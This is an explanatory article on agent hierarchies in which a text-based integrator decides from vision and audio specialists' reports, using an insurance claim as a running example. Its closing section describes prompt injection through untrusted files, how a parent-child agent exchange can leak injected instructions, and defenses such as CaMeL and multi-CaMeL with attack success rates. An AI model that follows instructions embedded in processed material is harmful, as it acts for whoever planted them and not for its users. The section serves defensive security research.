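# Agent hierarchies in which the deciding agent sees only reports from vision and audio agents

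## The design and its background

Some artificial-intelligence systems divide the processing of pictures, video and sound among several agents. One agent analyzes photographs, another analyzes recordings, and each reports its findings to a top-level agent, which decides what to answer or do. The top-level agent receives only these reports, not the photographs or recordings. It is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. An *agent* is such a model together with the software that lets it act, for instance by calling a tool or sending a query to another model.

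*Agent-Omni* (2025), a paper on coordinating existing models without retraining them, describes a user who submits material about a road accident: several photos, a dash-cam video, a recording of an emergency call, a police report and an insurance report. In the paper, the user only wants a summary. Suppose instead that the material belongs to an insurance claim. The claimant writes that the other driver ran a red light, and the insurer's system has to decide whether to pay, refuse or pass the file to a person. The photos show the damage, the video covers the moments before the collision, and the call contains a voice and any background sound the phone picked up.

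Each kind of input in that file is a *modality*. Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations & Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, use the word for any way in which we perceive or express a natural phenomenon, and place modalities on a spectrum from raw to abstract. Microphone recordings and camera images are at the raw end. The words of a speech recording and the objects in an image are more abstract, and concepts such as the intensity of a sentiment are more abstract still. *Raw input* here means the pixels or waveform before any agent has described or classified them.

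A *specialist* is an agent that processes the raw input of one modality and reports on it. The *integrator* is the top-level agent that combines the specialists' reports and decides. A *report* is any message from a specialist to the integrator, whether a transcript, a list of objects, a paragraph of description or a single number. The police report in the claim is an input, like the photos, because it does not come from a specialist. In Liang and colleagues' terms, the specialists move all the input towards the abstract end of the spectrum before the integrator decides.

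### What may not reach the integrator

The design requires that no pixels, waveform or learned encoding of them reach the integrator. Text is exempt because the two documents in the claim are already in words and the integrator could read them in full.

Learned encodings are banned because they would give the integrator a compressed kind of access to the photo. A learned encoding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture or a sound, in a form that other networks can use. It may carry detail that nobody has put into words, such as the angle of a wheel or a tremor in the caller's voice. Under the strict condition, the integrator can send a *follow-up question*, which asks a specialist to look or listen again, and the specialist replies with another report.

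A *native multimodal model*, by contrast, is a single model that takes in several modalities directly and reasons over them itself. Given the accident file, it would receive the video frames and the sound of the call together and could compare them at any level of detail it had learned to use. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the usual mechanism, which they call early fusion, in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*. The model treats image patches and audio slices as units in a sequence, alongside pieces of words, and the same layers relate them all to one another.

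Feature fusion is easier to confuse with the design, because on a diagram the two look alike: a box for vision, a box for sound, and arrows from both into a box in the middle. The difference lies in what travels along the arrows. Suppose one part of a network has turned a picture into features x₁ and another has turned a sound into features x₂. The simplest fusion that Liang and colleagues describe adds them up with learned weights to get a joint representation z:

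z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ε

Here w₀ is a constant and ε is an error term. A fuller version adds a cross term, w₃(x₁ × x₂), so that the effect of the sound can depend on the picture. These are all numerical operations inside one network. An integrator can also conclude that a horn matters because a car was in the junction at that moment, but only if one report mentions the horn, another mentions the car, and both give the time.

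A network that uses the sum directly as its prediction is a borderline case. The formula becomes ŷ = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where f₁ depends only on the picture and f₂ only on the sound. As a hierarchy, this is about the simplest possible version of the design, with two specialists that each report one number and an integrator that adds them. Liang and colleagues note that this form resembles late fusion. That label does not settle whether a system has this design, however, because Mokaria and colleagues use it for systems in which encoders turn pictures or sound into the kind of numbers a language model uses internally for words, and feed them in beside the text. Such systems break the strict condition, even when the language model was originally text-only.

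Using tools does not by itself make a system an example of this design, since a planner may call an image tool and also take the image as input. LLaVA-Plus, one of the systems that Mokaria and colleagues review, learned to call visual tools while working directly from pixels, so it would still have the picture if a tool returned a poor description. Mokaria and colleagues call the stricter pattern "delegated perception", in which a text-only language model calls vision and audio models and gets back captions, transcripts or the coordinates of objects. They reserve the term "multimodal agent" for systems whose core model takes in several modalities itself, so a system that processes photos, video and sound only through delegated perception does not qualify.

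It can be hard to tell whether a system's deciding agent sees only reports. If its model accepts only text, it cannot receive the original images or audio. Otherwise, the surrounding software has to withhold the files, and whether it does depends on how the developers wrote it. *Agent-Omni* is an unclear case. Its prompts give the top-level agent short summaries of the inputs, as the condition requires. But the workflow begins with a stage in which that same agent "examines" the inputs in order to summarize them, and in the experiments the top-level model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also serves as the image and video specialist. The model can therefore process images and video directly, and the description of the system does not rule out that it does so in its top-level role.

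### Forerunners

The idea of separate modules that exchange conclusions is much older than language models. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built a first speech-understanding program, Hearsay-I, in 1971–72. Erman and Lesser write in their tutorial *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* that it had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words and that its limits led to a more general successor, Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II handled 1,000 words, and Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly.

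Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs called knowledge sources. One extracted acoustic measurements from the signal, another recognized words, and another parsed phrases. Each posted its hypotheses in a shared database, the blackboard, instead of calling the other programs directly. A new entry could trigger any other program whose conditions it met. The blackboard had levels for phrases, words, syllables and smaller units of sound. Every hypothesis had a label from the set for its level (such as the word FLYING or the syllable ING), a position in time and a credibility rating. The blackboard could hold competing hypotheses at the same time. If the sound was ambiguous between "till" and "tell", and between "rings" and "brings", four versions of the phrase were possible, and evidence from other levels could help choose among them.

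Hearsay-II resembles the design of specialists and reports, including the fixed vocabulary and the credibility rating. But it handled only speech and had no integrator. Any knowledge source could post a hypothesis or change an existing one, while a control mechanism picked the most promising next step. Erman and colleagues note that others adapted the framework to understand images and to interpret data from several sensors.

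Marvin Minsky supplied the vocabulary and a broader picture. The abstract of his conference paper *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977) describes a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organized society of agents that communicate with one another. The paper is about how the simplicity of each agent affects communication between parts of a single mind. In the prologue to his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself", which he calls agents. These were far smaller than anything now called an agent. By Minsky's standard, a present-day specialist agent that describes a photograph in fluent English would be an enormous society of its own. The idea that intelligence can come from how the parts are joined carried over to present-day designs.

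For decades, there was no common language in which strong vision and sound modules could report to a general reasoner. Large language models made it possible to use English. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) connected existing vision, audio and language models through prompts, without further training. It turned long first-person videos into written logs of events, which a language model read to answer questions about the videos. The same method would turn the dash-cam footage of the accident into a page of timed entries.

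In their captioning system, a vision model compared a photo with ready-made lists of place types, object types, and numbers of people (six options, from none to many). The best matches went into a template, from which the language model GPT-3 wrote several candidate captions. The vision model then ranked the candidates against the photo, and the system returned the top-ranked one. Because a component with access to the pixels made the final choice, this version falls outside the strict condition.

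Zeng and colleagues' system scored 44.5 on 100 images from a standard test set for image captioning, using CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. The best earlier method without training on the task scored 18.0, and a method fully trained on it scored 152.4. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their system often failed to pass on details such as the color of a shirt, a facial expression or the relative positions of objects.

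A second experiment is closer to the design. The language model received a list of objects from the vision model, plus the text of the article that the image illustrated, and wrote the caption itself with no later check against the image. Over 9,691 test images it scored 38.9, against 11.3 for the best earlier system, which had trained on the task. But Zeng and colleagues also found that the language model could do comparably well from the article alone, so the score is little evidence of how much the vision model's reports contributed. They suggest that captions may follow closely from their articles, or that the language model may have seen some of the test material in training.

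A year later, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) explicitly linked this line of work to Minsky in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*. They also drew on a 2015 proposal by their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one neural network learns to question another by sending it lists of numbers and interpreting the numbers it gets back. Their societies used ordinary language instead. The largest had 129 members. In one of the smaller ones, two text-only language models answered a question about an image by questioning three vision models.

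### The design in 2026

Developers still build systems that delegate perception, although native multimodal models have since become common. Mokaria and colleagues describe delegated perception as the earliest and most modular approach, and native models as the current frontier. *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) divides "omnimodal" agents, which are meant to handle any mixture of text, images, audio and video, into two categories. In native agents, a single model perceives, reasons, plans and uses tools. In orchestration-based agents, a main agent, usually a text-based language model, delegates perception and action to sub-agents. The system presented in the paper is orchestration-based.

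They chose this design because, in their view, current omnimodal models still have trouble perceiving and acting at once, especially in tasks that take many steps or require a search for outside information. *Agent-Omni* argues instead that training one model on everything requires data in which text, images, video and audio belong together, which are expensive to collect, and that improving performance in one modality can reduce it in another.

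Zhang and colleagues qualify their definition with the word "usually", and their framework accepts different models as the main agent. Their formal description includes the images, audio and video in what the main agent observes at each step. This makes no practical difference when the main agent is a text-only model, but it might when the model accepts images.

Advocates of the design claim that engineers can test and replace its parts separately, because a new specialist only has to use the same *interface* (the agreed form of reports, anything from a fixed list of values to free text). They also claim that people can read the messages. Zhuge and colleagues made both claims in 2023, arguing that natural language works as a universal code between models and makes it easier for human observers to follow how a system reaches its answer.

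The design also has two main difficulties. The first is that the integrator decides the claim without anything in the video or the call that the specialists leave out of their reports. The second is that its decisions are hard to audit. A claimant who disputes a refusal may need someone to establish which agent went wrong and at which step, and in a system with many agents in several layers, the report the integrator read may itself be a summary of other reports.

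## How a question passes from raw input to decision

Agent-Omni handles a request in four stages, called perception, reasoning, execution and decision, all directed by one master agent. Between stages, the master agent writes its results as JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields, so that ordinary software can pick out one field and send it to the right model. In the insurance claim, the request is to decide whether the file supports the claimant's statement that the other driver ran a red light.

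### The claim in four stages

In the perception stage, the master writes a short description of each item in the accident file, before anyone has asked about the traffic light.

In the reasoning stage, the master plans, and the prompts printed in *Agent-Omni* forbid it to answer the user yet. It writes down what the user wants and a list of instructions for the specialists. Each instruction names one specialist and contains at least one question for it, though the prompt encourages more than three questions.

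The wording of these questions matters because a specialist receives only the question and the input in its own modality, not the claimant's statement or the other specialists' findings. The video agent could not answer "Did he run the red light?" because it cannot tell who "he" is. A usable question would describe the two cars and ask what color the signal facing one of them was as it entered the junction. The prompt suggests that the master include the user's original request among its first-round questions, but a specialist sees that request only if the master passes it on.

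In the execution stage, the software sends out the questions and stores each with its answer. In the main experiments, DeepSeek R1 answered questions about text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered those about images and video, and Qwen2.5 Omni answered those about audio. Because text also has its own specialist, the master receives answers about the police report, although the strict design would let it read the report in full. The paper's comparison of models lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as unable to process audio. If the dash-cam recorded a horn, the video agent would miss it, and the master would receive a report of it only if the software also sent the soundtrack to the audio agent.

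In the decision stage, the master combines the answers into a reply and judges whether the reply is complete. The table below follows one question through a first round. The field names come from the paper's schemas, and the contents are illustrative.

| Field | Stage that fills it | Possible content for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| `user_intent` | Reasoning | Decide whether the evidence supports the statement that the other driver ran a red light |
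| `agent_name` | Reasoning | Video agent |
| `questions` | Reasoning | What color is the signal facing the gray car as it enters the junction? At what second do the cars touch? |
| Answers, each stored with its question | Execution | Glare hides the signal. The cars touch at second 41. |
| `final_answer` | Decision | The file does not yet establish the color of the signal |
| `is_final` | Decision | False |
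| `suggestions_for_next_round` | Decision | Ask the audio agent whether the caller mentions the signal; ask the image agent whether any photo shows it |

If `is_final` is true, the system returns the answer to the user. Otherwise, the reasoning stage repeats with the suggestions as input, and the master writes new questions. By default, the master has three rounds in total. In the claim, the audio agent might report in the next round that the caller says the gray car "went straight through". The master would then have to decide whether that remark is enough to justify payment or whether to send the file to a person.

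Two instructions in the decision prompt push the master towards further rounds. It must start another round unless it is fully confident in its answer, and it must suggest improvements even when it declares the answer final. In practice it usually stopped early, with 93 to 94 percent of questions on the text tests ending after one round. On the image tests the share was between 71 and 81 percent, although the paper's running text puts it above 90 percent for both. The main exception was a test of exact positions and movements in video, where only 22 percent ended after one round and 76 percent after two. These figures reflect the master's own judgement of its answers, and no other agent checks that judgement before the answer goes out.

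### Asking the specialist again

The master agent in Agent-Omni is told in its prompt that specialists treat each question independently, so it has to write anything they need from the first round into its follow-up questions. In SeeingEye, a system for still images, two agents instead keep revising the same description of a picture.

In *SeeingEye*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call these agents the translator and the reasoner. The translator is a small vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together. The reasoner is a text-only language model that acts as the integrator. In the main experiments, the translator had 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and the reasoner had 8 billion. Given one photo from the accident file and a question about it, they would proceed as follows.

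1. The translator receives the photo, the question and the current description, which is empty at the start. It writes down what is visible. It may then call a tool that extracts printed text, a tool that parses tables, or a tool that divides the picture into a grid of four by four cells, selects the cells that matter for the question and describes that part more closely.
2. It works the result into the description and estimates whether the description is now sufficient. If not, it takes another step, up to a limit of three. Then it hands the description over.
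3. The reasoner receives the description and the question, with the answer options if there are any, and never the photo. It may run a short program to do a calculation. It then either answers or asks the translator for more. Its prompt allows an answer only at a confidence of 90 percent or higher.
4. If it asks for more, it states which visual details are missing. The translator goes back to the photo with this feedback and the old description, under an instruction to update the description instead of starting afresh.
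5. In the third such round the reasoner has to answer, however unsure it is.

Each agent has its own inner loop, and both sit inside an outer loop that runs between the agents. If every loop is limited to three iterations, each agent can take at most nine steps on a question. The forced answer at the end would be awkward for the insurer, because a reasoner that still cannot establish the color of the signal will have to choose between paying and refusing unless the permitted answers include "pass the file to a person."

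Zhang and colleagues present the description, named a "structured intermediate representation", as a data object whose separate fields the reasoner can ask the translator to refine. Their published schema has three fields: a caption, a confidence level (low, mid or high) and the reasoner's feedback. The caption, which is free text or a table, contains all the visual evidence. Most of the structure therefore supports the exchange between the agents and does little to organize what is in the picture.

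The worked example shows what the inner loop is for. The question was which animal appeared in a poster. The translator's first description mentioned a church building but no animal. The grid tool then found the poster and returned a caption of a person holding a dove. The translator added this to its description, and the reasoner answered in the first outer round. The reasoner didn't have to request more detail, because the translator already had the question and could detect that its description was too general. Agent-Omni's specialists can check their descriptions this way only as far as the master's wording allows.

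The translator has the question, but its prompt bars it from answering. It may not draw conclusions, calculate or use knowledge of the subject, and it must copy blanks and question marks exactly. For the claim, it could write that the lower lamp of the signal is lit and green, but not that the other driver therefore had the right of way.

Orchestra-o1, built by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SeeingEye), allows up to ten rounds, far more than either of these systems. At each round, its main agent either gives the final answer ("complete") or sends out one or more subtasks ("delegate"). Each subtask comes with an instruction, the relevant findings from earlier rounds, a choice of model and a selection of tools. The six available tools are image analysis, audio analysis, video analysis, web search, a tool that opens web pages, and code execution. The main agent cannot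 use any of them itself. Each sub-agent can take up to 30 steps.

In this system, the main agent creates specialists as it needs them. It makes a sub-agent the audio specialist for a round by giving it the audio tool. The sub-agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes. The system then condenses the sub-agent's work into a status, a result and a summary of its *trace*, the stored record of the messages and actions in a run, and adds the cost and the time taken. The main agent's memory stores the status, result and summary, along with the instruction, model and tools used to produce them. If the memory grows too long, the system compresses it.

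In one example, an audio clip stated that the festival of Mabon falls on the equinox, on September 23 at 7:49 in the morning, and a photo showed a famous clock. The task was to give the time in UTC, the international reference time. The main agent sent out two subtasks at once. One sub-agent extracted the date and local time from the clip, and the other identified the clock as the Prague Astronomical Clock and gave its time zone. The main agent then subtracted the two hours by which Prague is ahead of UTC in September and answered 05:49.

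Subtasks in the same round must not depend on one another, so that they can run in parallel. If K subtasks take times δ₁ to δ_K, a system that runs them one after the other needs

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K,

while Orchestra-o1 needs

max(δ₁, …, δ_K) + s,

where s is the time it takes to collect the results. Suppose that the photos take 5 seconds, the call 8 and the dash-cam video 20, with 1 second for collection. The round then lasts 21 seconds instead of 33. A search for the layout of the junction would have to wait for the second round, because the main agent first needs the street name that one of the sub-agents has spotted.

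The main agent may also retry a subtask that failed or came back incomplete. It can make the instruction more specific, add findings from other subtasks or pick a stronger model, so a different model may examine the video the second time. Sub-agents receive the user's original question for reference and are prompted to favor quick partial results over long searches. A sub-agent that has tried the same approach five times without success must stop and report what it found and what it could not find. An explicit report that the signal is not visible in any frame is useful for judging the claim, unlike a report that doesn't mention the signal.

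Training partly determines when the main agent stops asking. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open version of Orchestra-o1's main agent, with 8 billion parameters, by having another model grade its individual decisions. The overall quality of each decision, scored from 0 to 3, made up 60 percent of the reward. The agent scored 0 if it gave a wrong answer where the reference solution continued to delegate, and 1 or 2 if it sensibly delegated again where the reference solution had already finished. An unnecessary question is therefore penalized less than a premature answer, which seems right for an insurer, provided the extra rounds are cheap.

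### Who has the last word

In Agent-Omni, SeeingEye and Orchestra-o1, the same agent both answers and can ask again. Two other systems split these jobs between agents, with opposite results for the strict design.

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small vision-language model, the perceiver, with a large language model, the reasoner. At the start, only the perceiver has the image, the question and the answer options. The reasoner opens with a scripted message that introduces it as an expert and asks for the exact question, the options and a detailed description of the image. After the perceiver replies, the two take turns. The reasoner may ask for more details or propose a solution, and the perceiver responds. After at most five turns, the system prompts the perceiver to write the final answer.

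The reasoner therefore depends on the perceiver even for the question. In the claim example, the vision model would have to relay the claimant's allegation as well as describe the photo, because the reasoner would have no other source for either. Agent-Omni reverses this arrangement, so the specialists depend on the master for the request.

In a botanical example from the paper, the question asked which group an illustrated plant belonged to. The perceiver described long, narrow leaves like blades of grass and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. The reasoner considered grasses and sedges, and correctly chose sedges because they often grow in wet places. The same kind of vision model working alone had chosen grasses. The reasoner's choice depended on the perceiver's remark about water, which was an inference of the sort that SeeingEye's translator may not make.

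Huang and colleagues found that, without training, small vision models sometimes dropped out of their assigned role, which led to repetitive or confusing exchanges. To train the perceiver, the researchers had GPT-4o play both parts in simulated conversations about computer-generated charts and diagrams, and collected 12,145 questions with a conversation for each. The perceiver learned from these to write the opening description, reply to the reasoner and give the final answer, while the reasoner needed no training.

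Huang and colleagues let the perceiver make the final decision to keep the reasoner's conclusions consistent with the image, since an agent that has the image can notice when they are not. But the final decision then lies with the weaker model, which is free to disregard the stronger one. The captioning system of Zeng and colleagues departs from the strict design in the same way, with a vision model choosing among a language model's proposals. Huang and colleagues also tested a single-turn version, in which the perceiver reports once and the reasoner produces the final answer from that report. This version is closer to the strict design than the full system is, but it omits the follow-up questions.

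Zhuge and colleagues built a society of mind in 2023 to answer questions about images. Its five members are three vision-language models and two copies of the same text-only language model, one serving as organizer and the other as leader. The organizer reads the user's question and writes a sub-question, which all three vision models answer. The organizer then reads their answers and writes the next sub-question, and this continues for a number of rounds that the researchers set in advance. Finally, the leader, the agent furthest from the image, asks the organizer for a summary of the entire exchange and uses it to select an answer to the original question from a list.

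The system was asked how many suitcases in a photo had tags. The summary began with six neatly stacked suitcases, and the system concluded that four had tags. The leader could not ask for a recount because it can request only the summary. The number of rounds does not depend on whether the organizer's questions have been answered. If two vision models report a red signal and the third an amber one, the leader learns of the disagreement only if the organizer mentions it. This problem grows with each added layer of summaries.

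Here the integrator's work is split between the organizer, which combines the reports, and the leader, which decides. Zhuge and colleagues call this arrangement monarchical. They also tried a democratic one, in which the vision models could see one another's answers and vote on them, but it performed worse. They guessed that these vision models understood language too poorly to help with the final decision, and expected that stronger ones might change the result. The democratic version is outside the strict design because the voters have access to the image.

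### Degrees of strictness

The table compares the five systems. For Be My Eyes, the second column describes the reasoner, which is the closest to an integrator, although it does not give the answer. For the society of mind, the table describes the monarchical version.

| System | What the integrator receives | Who may ask again | Who gives the final answer | How strictly raw input is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
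| Agent-Omni | Short summaries of the inputs, and answers paired with questions | The master, within three rounds | The master | Doubtful: the master examines the inputs in the first stage, and the same model serves as image and video agent |
| SeeingEye | The question and one description, with a confidence level | The reasoner, within three outer rounds; the translator also looks again unprompted | The reasoner | Strict with a text-only reasoner |
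| Be My Eyes | The perceiver's account of the question, the options and the image | The reasoner, within five turns | The perceiver | Strict for the reasoner, but the agent that answers has the image |
| Orchestra-o1 | The question, and the status, result and trace summary of each subtask | The main agent, within ten rounds | The main agent | Strict with a text-only main agent; otherwise it depends on the software |
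| Society of mind (2023) | The organizer's summary | The organizer, for a preset number of rounds | The leader | Strict |

Each entry in the last column rests on one of two safeguards. Either the model accepts only text, or the software withholds the files from it. The first applies to DeepSeek R1 as the reasoner in Be My Eyes, to the 8-billion-parameter reasoner in SeeingEye and to both language models in the society of mind. Huang and colleagues relied on the second when they used GPT-4o as a reasoner and gave it only text. Someone checking the insurer's system could verify the first safeguard from the model's specifications, but would have to inspect what the software sends to verify the second.

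Orchestra-o1's trained 8-billion-parameter main agent derives from a text-only model, while the version with the best results used GPT-5, which accepts images. Zhang and colleagues include the media files in their formal account of what the main agent observes, but the prompt they print for it has fields for items such as the question, subtask history, tools and model prices, and none for a picture or recording. The sub-agents' prompt lets them analyze only images whose addresses the main agent has supplied in the task or its context. The main agent thus seems to pass on a photo's location without opening the photo. If the software follows the printed prompts, the GPT-5 version also decides without direct access to the media.

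Agent-Omni's printed prompts make it less clear that the master sees only text when it decides. The decision prompt tells the master to integrate the user's multimodal input, but the background information that the software fills in consists of summaries, earlier results and a list of available agents. The first stage is still the larger problem, because the master may process the photos and footage itself. Another component presumably describes the emergency call for it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not process audio. If the image and video agents wrote their own first descriptions in separate calls, and the software sent the master only text, the master would not receive the photos or footage either. The other three stages could stay as they are.

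## Replacing, testing and isolating the specialists

The case for modularity is that engineers can change or replace a specialist without changing the rest of the system, provided the integrator depends on it only through its reports and the reports keep the same form. The insurer could install a newer video model, test it on footage with known answers, retrain it if it misreads signals at night, and cut off its internet access, all without changing the audio specialist or the integrator.

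A stable interface guarantees that a new video agent will fill in the same fields as the old one, but not that the entries will mean the same thing. One model may attach "high" confidence to almost everything, another only to what is plain in full daylight. If the old agent always mentioned a visible traffic signal, the integrator could infer from a report that didn't mention one that the junction had no signal, and that inference might fail after the swap. The argument for swapping agents behind a stable interface therefore also needs the premise that the new agent's reports mean what the old agent's did. Engineers can check this fairly easily when the interface is a fixed list of values, but with free text they mostly have to run the whole system and see whether it still works.

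In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare such interfaces to those between microservices, the small separate programs that make up many large applications. They add that agents, unlike ordinary services, can plan, adapt and respond strategically to incentives. An agreed file format does not cover these behaviours.

### Replacing a specialist

In Be My Eyes, a small vision model (the perceiver) describes an image to a larger reasoner. Huang and colleagues directly tested the effect of swapping models by running two perceivers and two reasoners on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images from many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

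| Perceiver | Perceiver alone, before training | With GPT-4 as reasoner | With DeepSeek-R1 as reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reasoner gets only the text of the question) | – | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0 | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.1 | 62.7 | 69.7 |

With DeepSeek-R1, changing from Qwen to InternVL raised the MMMU score from 67.4 to 69.7, and scores on three other benchmarks rose by between 0.4 and 2.1 points. With GPT-4, the same change lowered the MMMU score by 1.9 points. InternVL scored 6.1 points higher than Qwen on its own, so its standalone score did not reliably predict its effect on the combined system. These are single scores without error margins, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, every combination did far better than the reasoner without an image.

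Both perceivers had also been trained for this collaboration on the same set of simulated conversations, so the swap involved retraining as well as replacement. When Huang and colleagues ran the Qwen and GPT-4 pair without this training, it scored 62.7 on MMMU instead of 64.6, so an off-the-shelf perceiver supplied most of the benefit. The training raised the perceiver's score alone only from 54.0 to 54.6, so a standalone test on MMMU would have missed most of the pair's improvement from training.

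Replacing the perceiver can also bring in knowledge of a new field. Huang and colleagues swapped in Lingshu-7B, a model for medical images, and gave it the same collaboration training without adding medical material. On the medical questions in MMMU, Lingshu alone scored 65.3 and GPT-4 without images scored 55.3, while the two together scored 74.0. GPT-4o, which received the images directly, scored 78.0.

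Replacing the reasoner made the largest difference. On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with diagrams, switching from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1 raised the score from 32.8 to 48.5 with the same Qwen perceiver, and the reasoner needed no training. The results of these swaps do not fully apply to the strict design, because replacing the perceiver in Be My Eyes also changes which model relays the question and writes the final answer.

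A similar argument applies to repair. Training one general model on new skills can damage its old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Hyland and colleagues argue that separate specialists reduce this interference because each can keep learning within its own field. If the insurer retrains the video agent on night footage, the audio agent's parameters don't change. The meaning of the video agent's reports may still shift, so the second premise matters here too.

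### Testing a specialist on its own

Hyland and colleagues propose that engineers verify each agent against a narrow contract. It would specify the agent's permitted inputs, outputs, tools and data, its resource limits, and the records it must keep for an audit. For the video agent, the contract could allow it to accept dash-cam files and answer questions about vehicles and signals, with answers about a signal's color limited to red, amber, green or "not visible". It could also deny the agent access to the payment system and require it to answer within 30 seconds and store the frame numbers behind each answer.

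The contract also needs to set maximum error rates for specific conditions, perhaps 2 percent wrong colors by day and 5 percent at night. It needs to limit how often the agent may answer "not visible" when the signal is in view, because an agent could otherwise meet the error limits by always giving that answer.

An agent can pass all these tests and still do badly in the system, because the integrator chooses the questions. Let a(q) be the agent's accuracy on questions of type q, and p(q) the share of questions that are of that type. Its overall accuracy is

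A = Σ p(q) · a(q).

Suppose the video agent is right 98 percent of the time about the positions of cars and 70 percent of the time about signals. On a test set where 90 percent of the questions are about positions and the rest are about signals, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 95 percent. If the integrator asks about signals half the time, the accuracy falls to 84 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. A new integrator may ask a different mix of questions or word them differently, so replacing one part can make another part's test results out of date.

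If a decision needs correct reports from three specialists and each is right 95 percent of the time, all three are right in about 86 percent of cases, but only if their errors are independent. Specialists built on similar models may be wrong in the same cases, so multiplying their accuracies can give the wrong figure.

Huang and colleagues sorted the questions in MMMU Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, by whether the Qwen perceiver alone, GPT-4o with the image, and the combined system had answered correctly. On more than half, either all three were right or all three were wrong. The next largest group was questions that the perceiver alone got wrong and the combined system got right, followed by questions that GPT-4o could answer with the image but the combined system could not, often because of errors in perception or communication. In a small share of cases, the combined system contradicted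 an answer on which both single models agreed, which no test of either model alone would predict.

The insurer would need to test the whole system on complete past claims as well as run component tests, and would have to rerun them after every replacement. Component tests can rule out an unsuitable video agent before anyone builds it into the system, and they help locate a fault when a full run goes wrong.

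### Keeping untrusted content away from the planner

The files in a claim come from outside the insurer and may contain wording addressed to the model that processes them. *Prompt injection* means getting a model to follow instructions placed in material it was only supposed to process. A hierarchy of specialists offers some protection, because an agent that can only write reports cannot make a payment. But withholding the pixels from the integrator is not enough, because a specialist that accurately transcribes a photographed document passes on any instructions in it.

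Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern. One language model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted material. A second, quarantined model reads the material and has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues turned the pattern into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, includes a description of how it works:

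1. The planning model receives the user's request, which counts as trusted, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer as a variable.
3. Each variable carries labels that record where the value came from and who may read it.
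4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the security policies and allows or denies the call.

For the accident claim, the program might get the color of the other driver's signal from the video agent, prepare a payment if the answer is red, and otherwise send the file to a person. The planner writes both branches before any model opens the video. The planner is more isolated than an integrator in the strict design because it does not even read the reports.

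The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel, with prompt injections added to the material in some runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. In the tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may explain part of that gap. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks. CaMeL's security holds up across these tests, but its task performance depends heavily on the configuration.

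CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a hierarchy is not secure in general, even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In one case in the proof, a parent agent calls a child agent, receives an answer that contains untrusted material, and then sends the child a follow-up instruction that depends on that answer. The child treats its parent as its user and trusts the whole instruction, so untrusted material now helps to determine the child's plan. The system loses its security guarantee even though each agent has followed its own rules. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such a sequence of calls.

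The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call from one agent to another into two channels. The first holds a plain-language instruction, and the interpreter rejects the call if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The second holds values that the child agent's planner cannot read. For example, the instruction might be "find out whether this street has a traffic signal at the junction", with the street's name in the second channel.

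Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator delegates to between two and four sub-agents. They ran five models, with 949 attacked runs for each model and setting. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1, though they warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively.

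These rules restrict the follow-up questions that Agent-Omni and SeeingEye rely on, because under multi-CaMeL a report can only determine which of the planner's prewritten questions is asked. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues more generally that plan-first designs are less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and revising its strategy.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the plan-first approach to operating a computer through its screen, a problem where it seemed least likely to work. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly queries a vision model about what is visible, checks the reply against an expected condition such as "a login page is open", and then acts. Because the planner has to anticipate what could appear, the programs averaged 213 lines and about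 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each program never ran.

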